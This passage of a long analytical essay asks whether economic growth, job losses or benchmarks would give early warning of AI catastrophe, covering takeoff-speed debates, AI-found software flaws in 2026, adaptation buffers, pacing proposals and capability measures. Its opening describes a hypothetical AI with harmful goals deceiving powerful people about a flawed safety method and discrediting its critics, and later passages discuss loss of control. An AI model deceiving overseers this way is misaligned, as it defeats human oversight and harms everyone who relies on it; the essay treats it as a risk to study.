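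An AI with harmful goals might achieve them without conquest, just by persuading powerful people that a defective safety method works and that the method's critics are paranoid. In 2020 Kokotajlo described those critics as a tiny group of researchers, but AI risk is now a subject of national politics, so they would be harder to sideline.

He also lists scenarios in which people do the damage. A government or company could use AI to silence its opponents, rival superpowers could keep their best systems to themselves so the economy never benefits, or AI propaganda could leave the public unable to agree on what to do. The 2024 elections partly tested the propaganda scenario, and far fewer fakes appeared than people feared. Kokotajlo's comparison with existing weapons is stronger evidence that a technology can make catastrophe possible without speeding up the economy. He wrote that dozens of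 actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could make the world economy grow much faster.

Regulation could also widen the gap. Kokotajlo credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with a scenario in which regulations keep AI from changing the economy until it is powerful enough to get around them. In that case, the more slowly AI spreads, the less warning people would get from economic growth. The economic arguments for slow diffusion are therefore a reason to expect gradual job losses, but not a visible boom before a catastrophe.

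### Would growth give a warning?

Kokotajlo argued mainly against a definition of slow takeoff by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In the field, "takeoff" means AI's shift from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one, as AI Impacts puts it. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years would require about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than any of the economists' median forecasts.

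The definition has the advantage that anyone can check it. Christiano expects a slow takeoff but gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He also expects growth to speed up before the point of no return. After discussing the essay with him, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano expects this because companies will be able to develop and release AI products much faster than earlier products, within the months or years before much better systems replace them.

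*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives some arithmetic that favours Christiano. The table follows an example in which AI can fully replace people and its output triples every year, while people's own output stays constant.

| Year | AI's output compared with people's | Growth of the economy that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 300% | 100% |

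The economy almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in what people produce takes it past double. The first one-year doubling comes in the fifth year, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. But there would be little warning in the growth figures. AI adds about 2% in the first year, which forecasters could attribute to an investment boom. The first unmistakable figure, 20%, comes two years before the one-year doubling.

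The example also assumes that people put AI to use as soon as it is good enough. A delay in adoption would push back every figure in the growth column without slowing the AI itself. The example shows that growth would speed up in stages, but it does not settle Kokotajlo's question, because the arithmetic does not determine when the point of no return comes, and it could fall in any of the five years.

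Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which the definition of a slow takeoff would mislead people. A government requisitions the country's large computing centres and builds an AI that is as capable as a person and costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents, and the point of no return passes quickly. But it is too expensive to change the economy until its price falls, so output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and economists would record a slow takeoff even though people had already lost control.

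AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so some economic growth ought to come first. Kokotajlo replies in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, another version of the essay, that AI might have to automate about 30% of people's tasks before growth speeds up, and that one of the dangerous abilities could easily be among that 30%. The figure is only illustrative, but the reply is reasonable because growth needs many abilities together, while a catastrophe might need only one.

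He concedes more to a related objection, that investors and customers would notice AI's value first, agreeing that the market value of leading AI companies is a much better measure than world output. Events since 2020 support this, as economic signs did come early, but in company accounts. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown many times over in two years, yet it is still only about a tenth of a percent of world output.

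### The European conquests

Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent for grave effects arriving before economic ones. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and controlled ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The Industrial Revolution is conventionally dated from 1760, and world economic growth sped up markedly only around 1850. Christiano had described a slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution made 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replied that, in that case, something like the conquests should come before the acceleration in growth.

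A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* used population figures to dispute the claim that growth was still ordinary in 1700. Average incomes rose slowly before industrialisation, so population is a rough guide to output.

| Population growth per year | UK | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
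| 1700 to 1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

A commenter pointed out that world population grew twice as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the previous five centuries, and Britain's nearly three times as fast. Kokotajlo replied that, in estimates of world output, an observer would not have noticed a new trend until 1700, when Europe's dominance was already settled. The commenter answered that even growth of 0.14% a year is fast if it lasts five centuries, since at that rate the population would have multiplied about 4,000 times over the 6,000 years from 5000 BC. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent is weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

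The table still gives him some support. Spain conquered more of the Americas than any other country, but its population growth hardly changed between 1500 and 1700. Someone at the time who looked for signs of Spain's power in its economy would not have found them.

The case is weak evidence for other reasons too. European diseases killed much of the population of the Americas, so technology does not fully explain the conquest there. India and China, where about half of the world's people lived, were still under their own rulers in 1700. Britain began its conquest of India in the 1750s, and European states took most of Africa only after 1880, when industrial growth was well under way. The point of no return therefore came before industrial growth in some places and after it had begun in others. This fits Kokotajlo's cautious claim, that either can come first, better than his claim that the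 point of no return probably will.

### Unemployment may need more capable AI than catastrophe does

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks an AI catastrophe could come before mass unemployment, though many people expect the opposite. He reasons that AI would have to be extremely versatile to put many people permanently out of work. If AI replaced every truck driver in the United States, more than 3 million people by his count, they would find other jobs, as workers have through centuries of automation. To keep them unemployed, AI would have to outperform them at almost everything anyone would pay for, which would require language, reasoning, dexterity and skill in dealing with people.

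An AI could be clumsy and bad with customers and still do the work of scientists and engineers, so it might need fewer abilities than an AI that makes less skilled workers unemployable. Karnofsky therefore sees a solid chance that AI able to do scientific work will come first. It could produce a burst of new technology, possibly including some that threatens human survival, while most people still had jobs.

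As of 2026, AI has sped up mathematics and AI research, while unemployment remains low and driverless trucks are still rare. Tom Davidson expects AI to take over AI research before it takes over the wider economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives a 30% chance that AI takes less than three years to go from automating a fifth of that research to automating all of it, and a 70% chance that it takes less than ten. That change would need no adoption outside a few laboratories.

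Karnofsky's argument is only about lasting unemployment, though. He deliberately leaves out temporary job loss, which he regards as part of the economy's normal turnover. If a third of office workers lost their jobs in three years, retraining them could take a decade, even if there was eventually work for all of them. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse even though displaced people find work. Either would be severe disruption, and neither requires AI that can do everything. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to wait for permanent mass unemployment as a sign of danger, but it is much weaker evidence that catastrophe would come before serious trouble in the labour market.

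It also assumes that AI scientists would have drastic effects soon after they arrived. That might not happen in medicine, where clinical trials are long, but it is more plausible in software and AI research, where computers can run most of the experiments.

### Attackers do not have to wait for adoption

The researchers Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, but they agree that some effects could come sooner. They set out this distinction in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepted that the economy so far looked as they would predict, with average growth and unemployment below 5%, but he found them much less convincing on safety.

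Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these are separate arguments. AI affects labour only after organisations adopt it, but attackers can use it without waiting for them. The harm they do depends on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can absorb attacks and recover. Slow adoption by companies is therefore not evidence that attacks will be few.

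Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to cope because defenders coped before. When the internet made it possible for malicious programs to spread by themselves, causing billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people who reported flaws, and got better at distributing fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defence went badly for a time, when teenagers could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now.

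A biological attack is harder to carry out than a software attack because the attacker has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and know things that nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate defences on these requirements, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The requirements slow an attacker much as reorganisation slows a company. But nobody can fix the human body overnight with an update, so a single successful attack could do far more damage than a software attack.

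### Software security in 2026

Software security is the best available test of these arguments, because AI's abilities there jumped within months. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing the model to the public, the company gave it to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026). Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explains that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

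*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws companies and researchers disclosed each month doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the public catalogue had recorded more than 100,000 for the year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. A modest number of skilled teams with access to strong models could cause this surge without wide adoption of AI.

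VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, found that published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 while exploited ones rose by only 10%, according to the Russian article *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026). Attackers had used about 1.4% of flaws, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, and the share was still near 1.4% in November. They had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI, or 1.3%, so flaws found by AI were no more likely than others to be exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

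One reason is that developers found many of the flaws in their own products and repaired them before publishing anything. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But the 1.4% is less reassuring than it looks, because if the share holds steady while the total number of flaws doubles, the number attackers use doubles too. If attackers eventually use 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, that will be about 1,400. In all of 2025, VulnCheck saw attackers use 884 flaws for the first time, up 15% on the previous year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

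The share also lags because attackers take time to start using published flaws. The flaws they began to use in early 2026 had been public for a median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers have therefore had little time to use flaws published in the autumn, when the total was rising fastest.

A count of flaws that researchers report also misses those that attackers find and keep to themselves, which come to light only when someone notices an attack. In VulnCheck's data, the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% in 2025 to 23% in early 2026, which suggests that AI had not yet helped attackers find many unknown flaws. But in Google's data, which run to August, exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Attacks on flaws that nobody had yet disclosed rose only from eight to 11 a month on average,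 but reached 22 in August, which could be chance. Google counts far fewer cases than VulnCheck, so the two sources may also be tracking different kinds of attack.

Repairs have fallen well behind discoveries. Anthropic said in May that Claude had found 23,019 potential flaws through Glasswing. By VulnCheck's July analysis, only 126 had entries in the public catalogue, and attackers had used one. In November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the reported flaws had been fixed. Some of the 23,019 may be false alarms, and large companies are coping better than the ledger suggests. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year before. Where software has only a few maintainers, their capacity to check and repair flaws is the bottleneck, so faster discovery only adds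 to the backlog.

### How far do older tools settle the matter?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools because defenders funded most of their development and have better access to the systems being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why language models, which build on decades of such tools, should call for extraordinary measures.

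The precedent applies better to finding flaws than to exploiting them. A fuzzer detects that a program failed, and a skilled person then has to work out whether the failure matters and what an attacker could do with it. Such people are scarce, which has limited both attackers and defenders. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find flaws and work out how to exploit them by itself. If models like it become widely available, the shortage of skilled people will no longer limit attackers.

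Narayanan and Kapoor think this will happen soon because they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. By that estimate, Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders a head start that was ending by the autumn of 2026. The figures that look best for defenders are from the first half of the year, mostly before the head start ended.

Defenders also face a delay that is missing from the analogy with fuzzers. Google can repair its own browser and send the new version to users, but a hospital has to test an update, find a time when it can switch equipment off, and employ someone to do the work. Hospitals install repairs slowly for the same reasons that companies adopt AI slowly. In 2026, an AI system found a serious flaw in widely used remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed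 within a week. The US cybersecurity agency recommends repairing critical flaws within three days once attackers are using them. Many of the poorly defended organisations on Narayanan and Kapoor's list would struggle to meet that deadline.

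## Can institutions adapt as fast as capability grows?

A hospital that takes two months to install a software fix is safe if attackers need three months to exploit the flaw, but not if they need four days. In most kinds of disruption, the harm similarly depends on how fast things change compared with how fast people and institutions adjust. Even an accurate forecast of what AI will be able to do is therefore a poor guide, by itself, to how much harm it will cause.

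For example, if job losses are steady, the number of unemployed people is the number who lose a job each month multiplied by the average number of months they take to find another. Suppose AI causes an additional 200,000 Americans to lose their jobs each month, and each takes six months to find another. After six months there would be 1.2 million more unemployed people, about 0.7% of a labour force of nearly 170 million.

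| Extra people displaced each month | Length of search | Extra unemployed | Share of labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 6 months | 1.2 million | 0.7% |
| 400,000 | 6 months | 2.4 million | 1.4% |
| 200,000 | 12 months | 2.4 million | 1.4% |
| 400,000 | 12 months | 4.8 million | 2.8% |

Doubling both numbers quadruples the extra unemployment. They are likely to rise together, because 400,000 people a month competing for the same vacancies would take longer to find work than 200,000 would. The smallest effect in the table would raise unemployment from November's 4% to 4.7%, about where it stood a year earlier. The largest would raise it to 6.8%, which would look like a recession.

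The actual numbers are much smaller so far. US employers attributed an average of about 13,000 job cuts a month to AI in 2026, a fifteenth of the lower figure in the table. That count leaves out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI.

The table assumes that everyone finds work eventually. In that case, a government can reduce the number of people out of work as much by cutting the search from six months to three as by halving the number displaced. But if growing industries could take on only 150,000 of the 200,000 people displaced each month, the number out of work would rise by 600,000 a year for as long as the displacement lasted.

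### Reducing the harm from AI that already exists

Many AI policies try to control which systems companies build or who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) considers what a society can do once a capability exists and has spread. It describes harm as a chain of events in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation means acting on the last three steps.

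One example from Bernardi and colleagues is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. What they call avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt, which the company can do by hiding its employees' contact details. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, which the company can do by training staff to recognise the emails. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, which the company can do by keeping false documents on its servers so that the thief can't trust what was stolen.

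Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3. A government can inspect a few large companies, but not everyone who can afford a good computer. Controls also block useful work, because removing an AI's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

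Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and measures whether it worked. AI makes the first step difficult because it often contributes to harm indirectly. For example, researchers still can't say how much of the fall in junior hiring is due to AI. The later steps can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

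The framework is useful for finding possible responses, but it doesn't show how quickly they would work. Remedies may be the quickest option for job losses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed tax incentives, a larger safety net and wage insurance, which usually makes up part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. Payments like these would not help anyone find work sooner, but they would make a long search less damaging.

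### How much time is there to prepare?

The time institutions have to prepare for a dangerous capability is called the adaptation buffer, the period between the capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the idea to argue against trying to keep such capabilities forever from people who would misuse them. The best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A government that wants to stop people from using AI to engineer smallpox would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, and the monitoring would become more intrusive and less effective.

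Toner's suggestions for using the buffer include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks to expect, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. To get more time, she says, companies can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can predict it earlier so that defenders start sooner. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner considered the buffer for that ability to have already begun.

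Estimates of the buffer's length vary. Toner wrote that it often takes only a couple of years before a laptop's gaming chip can handle a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster. Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent estimate, for publicly available models, is a few months at most. The estimates measure different things, because a model can be free to download but still need expensive equipment to run. The shorter estimate applies to an attacker who can rent that equipment.

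A few months is enough time to update a web browser but not to rebuild the computer systems of every water company. Toner accepts that the strategy could fail if the buffer is too short, or if several threats arrive at once during an economic upheaval. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that people could no longer control.

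### Is capability growing faster?

AI progress has sped up at least once before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the speedup happened around April 2024.

The most detailed evidence for 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models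 for the work.

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' models are. The industry-wide figure is probably the better guide for a government or a hospital, which has to adapt to the progress of the whole industry.

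Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and they may be too high. But they could be consistent with a doubling of progress, because if AI made 55% of the research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24 to calculate that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Other METR staff disagree.

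The public can't check the strongest part of METR's case. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Partway through the process, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities.

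Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is fair for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, while one indicator in the private version of the same report implied 1.97, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out. The difference is trivial, but anyone planning a response would have been told "less than two" when "about two" was closer to the truth.

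METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, so doubling the pace of progress on them does not mean that jobs will disappear twice as fast. The effect on misuse is more direct. Defenders can prepare for a new danger between its appearance in leading models and its appearance in publicly available ones. If public models trail the leaders by a fixed amount of capability, doubling the pace of progress halves that time. If they trail by a fixed number of months, the time stays the same, but twice as many new dangers may appear during it. Either way, defenders have about half as much time for each one.

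### How fast can governments act?

Governments can act within weeks when one official has the authority. In June 2026 a US executive order set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is enough time to test a model and find problems, but it is too short to prepare the people those problems would affect.

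New laws often take years. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, by which time lawmakers had added rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Britain's Royal College of Physicians published its report on smoking and lung cancer in 1962, and England banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2007. Retraining schemes can be slow to start too. In 1962 the United States created a scheme to support and retrain workers who lost their jobs to imports, but its conditions were so strict that nobody qualified until 1969. These are only a few cases, and governments have moved much faster in emergencies such as the pandemic, but only after the emergency had begun.

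A strong US law on AI faces obstacles after the November 2026 elections, even though voters of both parties want AI safety rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin explains that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which he thinks is probably achievable. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects narrower measures to pass sooner, such as tighter export controls and possibly protection for whistleblowers.

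A law needs tools and organisations to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined OpenAI's proposal for regulating the most advanced AI and found that most of what the proposal needs to work does not exist yet, including ways to measure risk and organisations to assess it.

Even a working oversight system may be too slow. Anthropic's June proposal would require a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year.

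### Slowing AI down

If institutions can't speed up enough, companies could slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November he proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help develop a stronger one.

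Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and fixed 18,000 security issues during the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's offer is like slowing to 85. If the most dangerous stage is six model generations away, as Häggström supposes, the rule would add 84 days of waiting in total, while the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal would add 12 to 18 months.

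Even those figures exaggerate the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model would do as much as they could have done in 75 days with the new one, so they would lose 15 days. Under the 14-day rule, they would lose just over two. If the new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 45 days in a 90-day wait. The rule would therefore slow progress most when AI was improving itself fastest, as intended, but it would give schools, courts and employers very little extra time.

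A rule that only Anthropic follows also does not slow its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Legislation would apply to everyone, but Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that required risk reports would achieve much, since a company could write one that met the rules but revealed little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

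*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a government able to shut down a model at once could also use that power to censor companies whose models it disliked. The institute wants officials to defend any shutdown before a judge, and acknowledges that strong free-speech protections would slow the response to a real emergency.

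### Building resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor think society can become resilient without slowing AI or restricting who can use it. In their Knight Institute essay, they use nuclear weapons to show how difficult such limits would be. Controlling those weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked as well as it did because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas AI software is far easier to copy.

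The best evidence for their view is that societies have adapted to dangerous technologies while continuing to use them. Pedestrian accidents in Britain rose and then fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, though cars remained common. Software companies learned to repair flaws faster as attacks increased. But both adjustments took many years, so they don't show that societies can adapt within months.

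Some organisations adapt quickly. Deezer was able to label AI-generated music and remove it from its recommendations because one company controls the service. Adaptation is slower when thousands of bodies have to act separately, as with hospitals and small government agencies that need to secure their computers. Slow adaptation partly protects jobs, since an employer that is slow to adopt AI is also slow to replace its staff with it, but it does not protect against attacks.

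Resilience and delay can be combined. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, supported their approach but thought some buffers would be so short that temporary limits on access might be necessary. That is close to Toner's position, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how long the limits should last and how much they should cover.

### Using AI to adapt faster

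AI can also help people adapt. Bernardi and colleagues recommend giving defenders access to the best systems, which can find and fix weaknesses before widely available models can exploit them. Amodei likewise expects AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built or maliciously used AI.

The evidence from software is mixed. Repairs have fallen far behind the flaws AI discovers, especially where software has few maintainers. But Anthropic, by its own count, made 18,000 fixes during a delay of about six weeks, or more than 400 a day. Although the issues may have been minor, this pace suggests that repairs can be fast when one organisation owns the systems, has strong AI and makes the work a priority.

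On unemployment, there is much less evidence. AI could help people write applications or learn a new trade, but it can't create a vacancy or do a trainee's supervised hours on a building site. If it cut the average job search in the earlier example from six months to four, the extra unemployment would fall from 1.2 million to 800,000, as long as job losses stayed at 200,000 a month. If AI also raised job losses to 300,000 a month, the extra unemployment would return to 1.2 million.

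## What would give earlier warning than present disruption?

A government that needs years to set up a retraining scheme can't wait for job losses to appear in the statistics, which are published late and then revised. When the US Labor Department published its figures for November 2026, it also cut 78,000 jobs from its earlier counts for September and October, according to the Los Angeles Times. To give earlier warning, an indicator has to change before the social effect appears. Its users also need to know whether it has already changed, and what besides AI could have caused the change.

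### Paid projects that AI can complete

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can do real freelance work well enough to satisfy a client. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI bought samples of past work from freelancers and kept 240 projects in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

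An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. They judge the work as a whole, because a design can meet every requirement in a brief and still look amateurish. The score is the share of projects on which AI does at least as well as the freelancer.

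| Date | Best model | Score | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Claude Opus 5.5, the runner-up in November, scored 21.3%, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months, which fits the table, although this can't continue for much longer because scores can't exceed 100%.

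A score near zero was a poor guide to later scores. In mid-2026 HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) told personnel managers that the score had "barely moved". By November it was ten times February's figure. Another of Mazeika and colleagues' measures had given an earlier hint of progress. Evaluators judged which of two agents' attempts at the same project came closer to success. By that measure, newer models were generally ahead of older ones in 2025, when every agent still failed at least 97% of the projects.

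Better testing conditions explain part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount. But earlier improvements to the testing conditions had hardly helped, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% with them. Fable 5.2 also scored more than twice Fable 5.1's 17.9%. With 240 projects, chance could account for about six points of that difference.

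The rise also affects whether a client saves money by trying AI first and hiring a freelancer only if it fails. This works on average if AI's success rate is higher than the cost of an attempt divided by the freelancer's price. The average project cost about $600, so at $150 an attempt the rate has to exceed 25%. The best score was below that in July and well above it in November. But checking the results adds to the cost, and AI tends to succeed on cheaper work. The six projects that Manus completed in 2025 were worth less than $300 each on average, and at that price AI would have to succeed more than half the time.

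Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do every remote job, because the projects involve no conversation with the client and no teamwork, and the brief contains everything the agent needs. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more time on delegating and checking. Epoch AI has tried a harder test on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 and the five other models tested still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

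The index has therefore moved, probably before most of the social effects. Freelancers who make logos, sound effects and short reports should feel those effects first. In the Netherlands, the number of young self-employed people in creative and language occupations has fallen from 13,000 to 11,000, but the Dutch statistics office does not say whether AI played a part. Stricter checks on false self-employment explain most of the wider fall in freelancing. Prices for such work on freelance platforms would be a better indicator.

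### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly software and research, and METR measures their length by how long a skilled person needs. It then tests a model on the same tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate at each length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, because the five hours is the time a person would need.

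METR's time horizon measure gave an early warning of the speed-up in AI progress. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) calculates from METR's updated estimates that they were growing tenfold a year, though it expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

By late 2026, the measure could no longer show which pace was right. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours at the end of 2025. A year later, the horizon would be about 16 hours at the slower pace and about 50 at the faster one. But only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* had already acknowledged in January 2026 that its enlarged task set contained few tasks the latest models could not do.

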